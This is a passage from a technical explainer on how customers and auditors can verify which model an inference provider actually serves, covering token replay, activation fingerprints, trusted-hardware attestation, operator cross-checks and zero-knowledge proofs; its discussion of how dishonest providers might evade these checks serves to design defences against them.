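On Qwen3-30B-A3B, Token-DiFR could not distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from the advertised 1.0, even with 10,000 tokens, because the variation between honest providers' set-ups was too large for the difference to show. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough.

An honest provider's tokens can also match the verifier's less often than those of a provider cutting costs. This happened with Qwen3-30B-A3B when the honest provider used Hugging Face's software and the other used vLLM with an 8-bit cache. The researchers left the Hugging Face runs out of their main honest group because they considered the divergence too large to treat as harmless. Another verifier could reasonably include them, but would then have trouble detecting the 8-bit cache.

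Rare bugs are hard to detect because averaging hides them. The researchers simulated a fault, a little like Anthropic's compiler bug, that made the software pick at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. The average score did not reveal the fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B, but a statistic that counted only the very largest scores detected it perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

The provider also has to cooperate by accepting a seed from the customer and revealing its sampling procedure. Some providers speed up serving with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. These providers would also have to record how they chose each token, and the researchers have only sketched how a verifier would use that record.

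Without a seed, the verifier can use cross-entropy, the average surprise of the provider's tokens under the claimed model. This test needs five to ten times as many samples as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, including quantization. A 4-bit copy tends to produce slightly more surprising text, but a dishonest provider can hide this by lowering the temperature until the average matches the value expected from the claimed model. In the researchers' tests, lowering the temperature made cross-entropy little better than guessing but hardly affected Token-DiFR.

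At temperature zero there is no noise, so the verifier doesn't need a seed. In November 2025 the researchers used this setting to test five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B, with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit weights, and Silicon Flow's resembled those of the 8-bit copy it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. To replay an answer properly, the verifier needs all the text the model received, including any hidden instructions.

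A dishonest host could also serve the genuine model only at temperature zero and a cheaper one at other temperatures. To rule this out, the clinic would have to re-run answers at the settings it normally uses.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal state

The activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its logits, carry much more information than the token it chooses. They differ slightly between a model and its quantized copy even when both choose the same token. In several methods, the provider therefore sends a compressed record of the activations with each answer. The verifier recomputes the activations by prefill and compares them with the record.

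Sending all the activations would take too much data. For Llama 3.1 8B, even those of the last layer take up about 262,000 bytes for every 32 tokens. Ong and colleagues' method, TOPLOC, keeps only the 128 largest values, because rounding affects small values most. The verifier needs both these values and their positions. To avoid sending the positions separately, the provider finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 pairs of position and value and sends its coefficients. The record takes 258 bytes per 32 tokens, or about eight bytes per token.

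Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC with four models and 2,000 prompts. It accepted every genuine answer and rejected every answer from a different model. It also rejected every answer written under a hidden instruction, even a short one to always praise tacos. Changing the type of GPU caused no false alarms. TOPLOC was less reliable at detecting a change in numerical precision, because the margin between 8-bit and 16-bit computation was small. Ong and colleagues suggest this check may only work when the provider and verifier use the same hardware and attention software.

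Activation-DiFR, the other method in *DiFR*, compresses the activations by random projection. The provider and verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix, which reduces several thousand activations to a few numbers while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. The verifier measures the distance between the provider's numbers and its own. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9997.

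Both methods can detect an 8-bit cache almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.999 and no more than 1% false positives, using less than one byte of data per token. They do this by recording only some of the tokens and fewer values for each.

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR, bytes per token | TOPLOC, bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of GPU | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, same type of GPU | 0.28 | 0.56 |
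| Qwen3-30B-A3B, different types of GPU | 7.25 | 32 |

SVIP, which Sun and colleagues proposed in 2024, does not require the customer to run the large model. It trains a small extra model to turn the activations into a fingerprint that the customer can predict from the question and a secret. Ong and colleagues object that a trusted third party has to retrain the small model regularly, and that a provider might learn the secret by signing up as a customer.

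### Why a matching fingerprint is not enough

A fingerprint shows that the claimed model processed the text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the clinic's answer, put the finished text through Llama 3.3 70B in one pass, and send the resulting fingerprint. The verifier would repeat that pass and find a perfect match. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC cannot detect this.

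*DiFR* argues that such a provider gains little, because it still has to pay to run the genuine model. That seems too strong, given the paper's own estimate that prefill is three to five times as fast as decoding. If the small model costs a tenth as much to run as the large one, writing the answer with the small model and fingerprinting it with the large one would cost roughly 30% to 43% as much as honest service. The provider would save less than with an ordinary swap, but the saving would still be substantial.

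Token-DiFR prevents this trick because it checks the choice of each token. The small model would often pick tokens that the large model, given the same noise, would not. The researchers recommend using both methods when the stakes are high. The fingerprint detects small changes in the computation, and the seed helps check that the text came from the model.

### When the weights are secret

All of these checks require the verifier to have the weights. For a closed model, the easiest verifier to arrange is a team inside the company. The team could replay a sample of each day's answers on a reference implementation that the serving engineers don't control. This might have caught Anthropic's August 2025 misrouting sooner, since the misrouted requests went to servers with a different configuration. Customers would still have to trust the company to report the result truthfully.

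An outside auditor with access to the tested checkpoint could question the public service from ordinary accounts, using seeds the auditor chose, and replay the answers on that checkpoint inside the company. This would address Reuel and colleagues' question of whether the deployed version is the one that someone evaluated. The auditor would also need the hidden instructions, the sampling settings, and a hash to confirm that the checkpoint was the tested one. A regulator could do the same if it had the power to demand the weights, as the European Commission now does.

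Using the auditor's own questions avoids exposing other customers' conversations, but the provider may recognise those questions and treat them differently. Sampling real traffic removes that risk if the provider must commit to its records before it learns which ones the auditor will check, but it requires letting someone read what customers wrote.

If the provider won't let any outsider hold the weights, the reference implementation can run inside a trusted execution environment. Guo and colleagues do this with Intel's version, using a copy of the model at 32-bit precision as the standard for comparison. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider divides the computation into blocks and publishes hashes of the values passed between them. The customer picks some blocks and recomputes them inside the protected environment. Matching hashes show that nobody has altered the records,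 and the recomputed values must agree within a tolerance for rounding. The customer must then trust the hardware instead of the provider. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust either, but they require much more computation.

### Operators that check each other

Some networks pay many independent operators to run open-weight models, and these operators can re-run one another's answers. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that accepts each answer by default but lets anyone challenge it. Other operators then re-run the challenged answer, and the original operator loses money if it was wrong. Because re-runs happen only after a challenge, the system usually costs about as much to run as ordinary serving. The computation must be exactly repeatable for a mismatch to prove that the operator was at fault.

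Proof of sampling, a 2024 proposal, checks answers at random instead of waiting for a challenge. Each operator puts down a deposit, and the network sometimes asks a second operator to repeat a request. Cheating loses money on average if *p* × *F* > *G*, where *p* is the share of answers checked, *F* is the penalty for being caught, and *G* is the amount saved per answer by cheating. If cheating saves a tenth of a cent per answer and the network checks 1% of answers, the penalty has to exceed ten cents.

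Verde, which the company Gensyn published in 2025, settles disputes between operators. The customer gives the same job to two or more operators. If their results differ, the operators compare hashes of their intermediate results to find the first operation where they disagree. By halving the range each time, they could search a million operations in about 20 rounds. A referee then recomputes only that operation, so it needs very little computing power. Verde includes software that fixes the order of additions across different chips, since honest operators would otherwise disagree constantly.

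Penalties make false alarms more harmful, particularly in schemes that tolerate some rounding. Ong and colleagues warn that a malicious customer could search for prompts that magnify rounding errors and so make an honest operator fail the check. They leave a defence to future work.

These schemes also need at least one honest operator among those doing the work or the checking. Verde gives the right result as long as one of the chosen operators is honest, and proof of sampling assumes that the second operator isn't colluding with the first. If all the operators run the same 4-bit copy, their answers agree, nobody raises a dispute, and the customer pays for several runs of the wrong model.

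## Can trusted hardware vouch for the deployed system?

To replay an answer, a verifier needs the weights, which the developer of a closed model will rarely share. With trusted hardware, the customer can instead check a hash of the weights. The chip that runs the model signs a statement about the software it loaded, and that software reports the hash. On recent chips this often slows the service by only a few percent. But the customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that the provider hasn't tampered with a machine in its own building. Several companies already run services on such hardware, mainly to keep conversations private, but few let an outsider confirm which model answered.

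### How a chip signs for its software

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that protects the code and data inside it from the machine's operator. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written programs. According to MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, newer ones can hold a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), so a provider can run ordinary software in them.

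Suppose the clinic's host runs Llama 3.3 70B in such an environment. The two sides then go through these steps to produce and check an attestation, the hardware's signed statement about its code:

1. The host starts the virtual machine. As each piece of software loads, the machine hashes it and adds the result to a running total called the measurement.
2. The software inside the environment generates a pair of keys. The private key never leaves. The public key lets anyone encrypt a message that only this environment can read.
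3. The clinic sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs the measurement, the public key and the nonce with a signing key that its manufacturer has certified.
5. The clinic checks the result.
6. If everything is in order, the clinic encrypts its question with the public key and sends it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three checks for step 5. The signature must trace back to the manufacturer's certificate, the measurement must match a reference value the verifier trusts, and the nonce must be fresh. Without a fresh nonce, the host could record a valid statement and replay it later. Step 6 matters just as much, because if the clinic sent its question unencrypted, the host could show a valid attestation from one machine and answer from another.

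The measurement is a chain of hashes. After component *k* loads, its new value is

*m*ₖ = Hash(*m*ₖ₋₁ ‖ Hash(component *k*))

so a change to any component, or to the order in which they load, gives a different final value.

A model of this size also needs GPUs, which have to be inside the protected area. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe how Intel's and Nvidia's products do this together. The GPU starts in a protected mode, produces its own attestation, and encrypts its traffic with the processor and other GPUs. It releases the keys for that traffic only after the attestation checks succeed.

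### Adding the weights, the settings and the answer

The chip measures software as the machine starts, but that measurement doesn't identify the model. Cai and colleagues extend the measurement to the weights in stages. The processor measures the core of the operating system and its start-up files, one of which is a program that checks the disk. The serving software on the disk then hashes the weights. In *Attestable Audit* (2026), the serving software similarly puts the hash of the weights it has loaded into the signed evidence.

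The chip never examines the weights. The clinic trusts the hash because it knows which program computed it and either has read that program's source code or trusts somebody who has. The serving software therefore has to be open to inspection, but the weights can stay secret.

For Llama 3.3 70B, the clinic can hash Meta's published file and compare the result with the reported hash, unless the host serves a 4-bit copy, which would have a different hash. With a closed model, the clinic can learn little from the hash alone. Cai and colleagues suggest treating the model's name as an alias for one hash, so that customers would notice if the weights behind the name changed. The hash is much more useful if an auditor's report contains the same one.

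The weights are only part of the served configuration. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), which is about providers steering a model's answers without disclosing it, proposes one attestation that also covers the sampling settings, the serving code, the time, and any rules that alter or filter the output. To tie the attestation to a single answer, the environment can include hashes of the question and the answer:

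signature = Sign(*m* ‖ H(weights) ‖ H(settings) ‖ H(question) ‖ H(answer) ‖ time)

Here *m* is the measurement, H is a hash and "settings" includes any system prompt. Bicakci designed a record of this kind for public agencies that use a language model to score grant applications. If an applicant appeals, an independent board could confirm which model and scoring rules produced the score without revealing either to applicants.

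A signature like this could establish the first three of the five claims a provider might make: the weights, the precision and sampling rule, and the hidden instructions. It could also cover a safety filter that runs inside the same environment. But it doesn't cover anything the software reads without hashing. If the server fetches its system prompt from an outside database for each request, the provider can change the prompt without invalidating the signature.

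Only a signature from the hardware can vouch for which weights ran. *AEX* (2026) describes a format in which a provider or gateway signs each request together with its answer, so that a customer can tell if someone in between altered either. The paper states that this does not prove which weights ran. A dishonest provider or gateway could still sign a false statement.

### Reproducible builds and public logs

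A measurement is a long string of letters and digits, which is useful to the clinic only if it knows which software produces it. A provider can publish its source code, but computers run compiled programs. Compiling the same source twice often gives slightly different files because the compiler has recorded a date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who compiles the published source gets an identical file and the same measurement. Without a reproducible build, the clinic could read harmless source code while the host ran a program built from something else.

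The clinic also has to know that everyone else sees the same reference value. Otherwise, a dishonest provider could give one customer the measurement of a special build and give other customers a different one. A transparency log prevents this. The provider can add entries to this public list, but nobody can change or remove one without detection. If customers' software accepts only measurements on the list, the provider must publish an altered build's measurement before running it. The provider can still do this, but the log keeps a permanent record that researchers can investigate.

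### A certificate for the audit and one for each answer

Together, these parts could show whether the deployed model is the audited one. Reuel and colleagues outline a two-stage process. In the first stage, the developer loads the whole pipeline, meaning the model and whatever processes its inputs and outputs, into a group of TEEs. An auditor examines the pipeline inside the TEEs, then requests a certificate from them that identifies exactly what was examined. The certificate goes into a public registry. In the second stage, a user's software requests a certificate with every answer and checks that it matches the one in the registry, which it won't if the pipeline has changed in any way.

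Spot checks cover only a sample of questions, but if the clinic's software refuses to send questions to a machine without a matching certificate, the evidence covers all of the clinic's own traffic. The provider can't gain by recognising test questions, because every question gets the same check. The certificates don't cover what other customers receive.

Frequent updates are a problem here too, because harmless changes would often stop certificates from matching. Reuel and colleagues list several other open problems. All testing and serving would have to happen inside TEEs, and they expected this to be slow enough to limit the method to a few critical systems. Users would need a simple signal, like the warning a browser gives for a website without a security certificate. It was also unclear how well the arrangement would stop an auditor from copying the weights.

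Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version. Their protocol has three parts:

1. **Preparation (optional).** The developer sends the encrypted model to a TEE, which makes a quantized copy. The TEE hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement that links the two hashes.
2. **Audit.** The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's attestation. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test questions and test software. The TEE runs the tests, releases only an overall score, and publishes a signed statement that links the model's hash, the audit's hash and the score.
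3. **Use.** A TEE loads the model for customers and shuts down if its hash differs from the one in the public record. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the question, the model's hash and the audit score.

Because neither side sees the other's secrets, the developer can't train the model on the test questions and the auditor can't copy the weights. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that customers might still extract information about the model by asking it enough questions.

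The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B with 4-bit weights on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a type of TEE without a GPU. The researchers used 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU for multiple-choice questions, XSum for summaries, and ToxicChat for attempts to provoke toxic answers. They compared the TEE to an ordinary processor using the same number of cores and to a GPU running the model at 16 bits.

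| | TEE, 4-bit | Ordinary processor, 4-bit | GPU, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token answer takes almost three minutes. Very little of this delay comes from the TEE, which was only about 10% slower than the ordinary processor. Using the TEE roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine. Most of the remaining expense comes from running without a GPU. By Schnabl and colleagues' figures, inference in the TEE costs about 48 times as much as inference on a GPU. The overall ratio they report, 21.7, is for the ordinary processor.

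### When a quantized copy takes the test

The preparation step was needed because the TEE had too little memory for the full model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could have the small copy audited, serve the full model, and use the signed link between the two hashes to convince others that the audit is a valid approximation.

The link proves that the small copy came from the full model, but not that the two behave alike. On MMLU, the 4-bit copy scored 7.5 percentage points below the 16-bit model, which the researchers attribute to the lower precision and a smaller limit on input length. In the toxicity test, the copy gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 and the full model gave 13. With so few cases, the test could miss a noticeable difference in how dangerous the two models are, in either direction.

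It is safer to audit the file that customers will get, and newer hardware makes this possible for much larger models. *Attestable Audit*, a separate paper despite its nearly identical title, runs the benchmark on a GPU with its own TEE. The certificate links a score, such as one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in a prompt, to the hash of the secret weights. When the server later reports that hash to a customer, the customer knows the score belongs to the model in use.

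### What the commercial systems prove

The main commercial systems were developed to assure customers that nobody, including the company itself, can read what they type, rather than to show which model is being served.

In June 2024, Apple announced a system for handling requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the device chooses servers whose attested measurements appear in a public log and encrypts each request so that only those servers can read it. Apple promised to publish the software image of every production build, provide tools for examining it, and reward people who find flaws. It allowed itself up to 90 days after a build enters the log to publish the image, so customers may use some software before researchers can examine it.

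This is strong evidence about the software but weaker evidence about the model. The request specifies a model, and Apple protects the model files against alteration in the same way as the code. But the log, as Apple described it, lists measurements of code, and Apple did not promise to publish a hash that would let an outsider recognise a particular set of weights.

Google followed in November 2025 with a system for its Gemini models, described in *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025). The customer's phone checks the attestation of the first server in a chain, and that server passes the request through others to the machines that run the model. Each server checks the next against Google's "internal reference values". Before its server programs handle traffic, Google publishes their hashes in a public ledger. Outside experts could not yet inspect the attestation evidence itself, but Google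 planned to allow that in later releases.

The customer therefore relies on Google's own checks for the model at the end of the chain. Google did commission an outside review from NCC Group (2025), a security company. The review took 100 person-days and covered the overall design and the part that serves the model, but not the AMD-based platform that protects the servers at the start of the chain.

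Anthropic has described plans more than a product. Its *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* says the company is "researching and building" the technology, partly to protect its weights from theft. The accompanying design report, Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), separates the goal of keeping the customer's data confidential from that of keeping the model confidential. Under the first goal, it lists an optional requirement that customers be able to verify that the program handling their data is the genuine AI system. Without this, the data may still be private, but customers have to trust the model owner that the program is genuine.

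Microsoft Azure's confidential inference service may come closest to proving which model it runs. Bicakci describes it as running a language model inside an Intel trusted execution environment (TEE), with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the serving software and the system prompt.

Many such services could run on Nvidia hardware. *Attestable Audit* lists Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin as Nvidia GPU generations that support a TEE. Nvidia's attestation identifies the GPU and its protected state. Whether a customer can also identify the model depends on the software the provider runs on the GPU.

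| System | What the evidence identifies | Can an outsider confirm the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute | Server software, checked against a public log | Not from the log as Apple described it |
| Google Private AI Compute | Server software, with hashes in a public ledger | No, Google checks the model servers itself |
| Anthropic's 2025 design | Whatever code and weights the operator chooses to measure | Optional |
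| Azure confidential inference, as Bicakci describes it | Approved versions of the model, software and system prompt | Yes, by version |
| Nvidia confidential computing | The GPU and its protected state | Only with suitable software on top |

### How much it slows the service

Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one H100, a Hopper GPU, with and without the TEE. With one request at a time, the TEE reduced output from 117 tokens per second to 99, or about 15%. With 64 requests at once, which is closer to a busy commercial service, it reduced output from 971 to 943, or about 3%. The first token took 9% longer to arrive with one request and 16% longer with 64, a delay of only 6 to 11 milliseconds.

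Attestation seems to add little overhead to a protected machine. *EnclaveX* (2026) tested a system that handles attestation for a model on an H200 GPU and found no slowdown beyond what the TEE itself causes.

Large models need several GPUs, and trusted hardware now supports this, though in 2025 both Reuel and colleagues and Schnabl and colleagues described that support as mostly or entirely missing. Asad and Grunseid, who work at a company called Confidential.ai, tested Nvidia's Blackwell B200 GPUs in groups of up to eight. MiniMax-M2.7 in the table is a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights.

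| Set-up | Loss of output with the TEE on |
|---|---|
| One GPU, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% |
| One GPU, Qwen2.5-72B, adapted software | About 1% or less in most tests, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 3% |
| Eight GPUs, MiniMax-M2.7, short answers | About 14% |

The GPUs calculate as fast as before, so the large losses in speed come from communication. Each command from the processor to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer when it is encrypted. In one test, the serving software sent about 185 commands at each step of generating text, which added about 2.2 milliseconds and brought the time per step from 4.5 milliseconds to 6.8. Bundling the commands together avoids most of this delay. Encrypting the links between GPUs also reduces the links' capacity by 10% to 18%, which matters most when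 the prompt is long and the answer is short.

A provider that installs the standard software and just turns on the protection could therefore lose a third of its output, and might wrongly conclude that the method is impractical. The low figures come from one carefully tuned machine. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long attestation or starting the protected machine takes, and they did not test models spread over several machines. Even so, the overhead is far smaller than that of FlashProve, Anthropic's cryptographic prototype.

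### Who signs

A TEE replaces trust in the provider with trust in the chip's manufacturer. The manufacturer could certify a false signing key, a government could order it to, or someone could steal the keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list the secrecy of these keys among the guarantees that the whole system depends on.

The clinic is usually better off trusting the chip manufacturer than the host. Intel and Nvidia have nothing to gain if a small host replaces Llama 3.3 70B with a cheaper model, and they have a lot to lose if customers stop believing their signatures. This benefit is smaller when the manufacturer and the provider are the same company. Apple designs the chips, runs the servers and supplies the model. Google's model servers use its own chips, and in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon made the security hardware and owned the building. The signature still helps against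 a rogue employee or an honest mistake, but it can't show whether the company itself is telling the truth.

A separate verifier helps only partly. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes a service in which Intel, rather than Cohere, checks the attestation. When the server also has an Intel processor, Intel is checking its own signature.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several manufacturers, so that each reader can rely on the one they trust. This makes the result harder to fake, but it also makes the weights easier to steal, because breaking any one TEE is enough to leak them. Rival states would find this arrangement harder to use, since each might suspect any manufacturer subject to the other's laws.

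### Who has the machine

The provider is the party under suspicion, and it can open its own server and work on it for months, so a TEE used here must withstand physical tampering as well as the operator's software. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published attacks on this kind of hardware that make a valid signature weaker evidence, especially when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Manufacturers have updated firmware to counter some of these attacks, and they treat physical attacks as outside what their products protect against.

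Firmware updates help because the measurement covers the firmware. Once someone discovers a flaw, verifiers can stop accepting the affected versions, as Schnabl and colleagues point out. This doesn't protect against a physical attack that no update can fix.

Providers can also make the hardware difficult to open without leaving a trace. Apple photographs the components of each server at high resolution before sealing it and switching on a tamper sensor. It inspects the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Apple's *Management’s Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2025) includes an examination by the accounting firm Ernst & Young of Apple's claims about how it prepared these servers in the year to July 2025.

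Apple also hides who sent each request, so that an attacker who controls one server can't steer a particular person's data to it. This protects privacy well, but it doesn't stop a provider from substituting a cheaper model to save money, because the provider can do that without knowing who sent each request.

Reuel and colleagues discuss enclosures that show damage or erase a chip's secrets when someone breaks in. These are hard to fit to AI chips, which need openings for strong cooling and for very fast connections to neighbouring chips. There is also little evidence on how well they work in practice.

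A small host that wants to cheat would probably find it easier to skip attestation than to attack its own servers. A large company or a government with more at stake might think an attack worth the effort, and a verifier worried about that would need seals, inspections or cameras as well as signatures.

### Chips without support

Many AI chips have no TEE. Nvidia's support began with the Hopper generation, so a host with older GPUs would have to replace them to get it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which a TEE on the main processor treats the AI chip as an extension of itself, though the AI chip then can't sign a report of its own state. Google has a hardened version of its own chips that it calls comparable to a typical TEE, but the customer depends on Google's account of the hardening.

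The greater obstacle may be that providers have little reason to adopt TEEs. Cai and colleagues consider TEEs the most robust defence against substitution but name provider adoption as the main barrier. A provider would have to open its serving software to inspection, publish measurements for every update and tune its systems to avoid the slowdown. Some providers already have a reason to do most of this because their customers want private conversations. For them, adding a hash of the weights would be a small extra step.

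### Faults that a valid signature would miss

An attestation shows that the intended software ran, not that it worked correctly. Anthropic's bugs of August 2025 included misrouted requests and a compiler fault. If an attestation had covered each server's configuration, customers' software could have detected the misrouting on the first affected request. The attestation would not have revealed the compiler fault, because the servers were running exactly the software that Anthropic had meant to install.

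## Can a provider prove it without revealing the weights?

A provider can do this for short answers with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a particular set of secret weights produced an answer. The customer can check the proof without trusting the provider or the manufacturer of its chips. FlashProve, the prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, produces such proofs for a model with 400 billion weights. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, but producing it takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model. A provider could manage that for a small random sample of requests. The harder problem is that the proof covers a copy of the model converted to whole numbers, and providers normally serve a different version.

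### What the proof states

Let *W* be the provider's secret weights, *r* the random string in its commitment, *c* the published commitment, *x* the text the model received and *y* the text it returned. The provider proves this claim:

"I know *W* and *r* such that Commit(*W*, *r*) = *c* and Model(*W*, *x*) = *y*."

The clinic sees *c*, *x* and *y* but never *W* or *r*. Any hidden instructions the provider adds are part of *x*, so the proof will fail if the clinic checks it against only the text it sent. The provider would have to show the clinic those instructions or commit to them as a second secret.

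A zero-knowledge proof must have these properties:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest provider can produce a proof that passes.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, a dishonest provider has almost no chance of producing a proof that passes.
- **Zero knowledge:** the proof tells the customer nothing except that the claim is true.

A rival can still learn about the model from its answers, but the proof adds nothing to what they reveal.

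### Checking a product without redoing it

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. One matrix holds the activations for the text so far, and the other holds weights. In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the result of such a multiplication.

Suppose the provider multiplies *A* by *B* and claims that the result is *C*:

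| Matrix | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1, 2 | 3, 4 |
| *B* | 5, 6 | 7, 8 |
| *C* | 19, 22 | 43, 50 |

After receiving *C*, the verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and calls the pair *v*. If *C* really is *A* × *B*, then multiplying *v* by *B* and then by *A* must give the same result as multiplying it by *C*:

*B* × *v* = (5×3 + 6×5, 7×3 + 8×5) = (45, 61)

*A* × (45, 61) = (1×45 + 2×61, 3×45 + 4×61) = (167, 379)

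*C* × *v* = (19×3 + 22×5, 43×3 + 50×5) = (167, 379)

The results match. If the provider had claimed 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 384, and the check would have failed.

A wrong answer can pass by luck. If the second row of *C* were 48 and 47, the last number would still be 379. A provider who knew *v* in advance could choose such a row, so it has to hand over *C* before seeing *v*. A wrong *C* then passes only if the verifier's random numbers happen to cancel out the error. If the verifier draws each number from two billion possibilities, the chance of this is at most one in two billion.

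A proof is zero knowledge if someone who doesn't have the weights, but knows the verifier's random choices in advance, could fake a proof that looks just like a real one. In that case, a real proof can't contain any information about the weights.

For 2-by-2 matrices, the check takes 12 multiplications and redoing the work takes only 8, so the check is slower. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the check takes 3*n*² multiplications and the ordinary method takes *n*³. At *n* = 8,192, the width of Llama 3.3 70B, the check takes about 2,700 times fewer multiplications.

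But the verifier has to multiply by *B*, which holds the weights, so Freivalds' check alone can't keep them secret.

### From one product to a whole network

The sumcheck protocol, which dates from 1990, solves this by reducing the whole product to a claim about one number from each matrix. It begins by turning each matrix into a formula. If the rows and columns are numbered 0 and 1, the three matrices become:

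*A*(*i*, *k*) = 1 + 2*i* + *k*

*B*(*k*, *j*) = 5 + 2*k* + *j*

*C*(*i*, *j*) = 19 + 24*i* + 3*j* + 4*ij*

For example, *A*(1, 0) is 3, the first number in the second row of *A*. The formulas also give values for rows and columns that don't exist, such as row 3. The formulas for two different matrices give different values at almost every point, so one random point is usually enough to tell the matrices apart.

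If *C* is the true product, then *C*(*i*, *j*) = *A*(*i*, 0) × *B*(0, *j*) + *A*(*i*, 1) × *B*(1, *j*) at every point. The two sides check it like this:

1. The verifier picks a random point, *i* = 3 and *j* = 5. The formula for *C* gives 19 + 72 + 15 + 60 = 166.
2. The provider sends a formula for the terms of the sum, *p*(*k*) = *A*(3, *k*) × *B*(*k*, 5) = 70 + 24*k* + 2*k*².
3. The verifier checks that *p*(0) + *p*(1) = 70 + 96 = 166.
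4. The verifier picks a random *k*, say 4, and calculates *p*(4) = 198.
5. The verifier now needs only *A*(3, 4), which is 11, and *B*(4, 5), which is 18. Their product is 198, so the check passes.

A provider with a wrong *C* would have to send a false *p* to pass the third step. Two different formulas of this type agree for at most two values of *k*, so the last step would almost certainly detect the false *p*. For a matrix with 8,192 columns, the protocol repeats steps 2 to 4 for 13 rounds, each of which halves the number of terms (2¹³ = 8,192).

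The verifier can't compute *B*(4, 5) without the weights, so the provider proves that the weights in its published commitment give 18 at that point. Because 18 itself reveals a little about the weights, zero-knowledge systems mask such values with random ones.

The other number, *A*(3, 4), is computed from activations, which the previous layer of the network produced. The verifier therefore runs the protocol again on that layer and continues backwards until it reaches the input text, which it already has.

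The provider and customer don't need to exchange messages for every step. The provider can hash everything it has written so far and use the hash as the next random challenge, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. It can't control the challenge, because any change to its messages gives a different hash. This produces a single file that anyone can check later. Cryptographers call a short proof of this kind a zkSNARK, for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge".

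### Softmax, rounding and whole numbers

Sumcheck works well for addition and multiplication, but a language model also needs other operations. In attention, for example, a function called softmax turns scores into shares that add up to 1:

shareᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

No short formula of additions and multiplications equals the exponential function. Provers usually rely on a lookup table instead. Everyone agrees on a table of inputs and outputs, and the provider shows that every pair it used appears there. One method, called logup, encodes each pair as a single number and checks at a random value *X* that

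Σ 1/(*X* − *a*ᵢ) = Σ *m*ⱼ/(*X* − *t*ⱼ)

where the *a*ᵢ are the pairs the provider used, the *t*ⱼ are the rows of the table, and *m*ⱼ is the number of times the provider used row *j*. A pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction to the left side that nothing on the right can match.

Sumcheck lets the verifier check a huge matrix product using a few numbers, but a lookup requires the provider to account for every input and output. With a 1,024-token text, each attention head (one of many parallel copies of the attention step) computes about 525,000 scores, each of which needs an exponential. A model with 40 heads in each of 48 layers therefore needs about a billion exponentials. Computing them takes little time in ordinary serving, but proving them can be much of the work in a proof. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the number of exponentials.

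The proofs also need exact arithmetic. Graphics processors use floating-point numbers, which they round after almost every operation, and a prover would have to justify each rounding separately. Provers therefore convert the model to integers and do arithmetic modulo a large prime, keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. Sumcheck's guarantee that two different formulas rarely agree also depends on this kind of arithmetic.

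To multiply 0.37 by 1.5, for example, a prover might scale both numbers up by 100 and store them as 37 and 150. The product is 5,550, which is scaled up by 10,000, so the prover divides by 100 and rounds to 56. That stands for 0.56, while the exact answer is 0.555. The prover needs another lookup to show that it rounded correctly, but it can add up thousands of products first and then round only the sum.

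### How the cost fell

In 2024, zkLLM was one of the first systems to handle models of a useful size. It took about 15 minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion weights, according to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026). *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) took under 25 seconds to produce one for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019.

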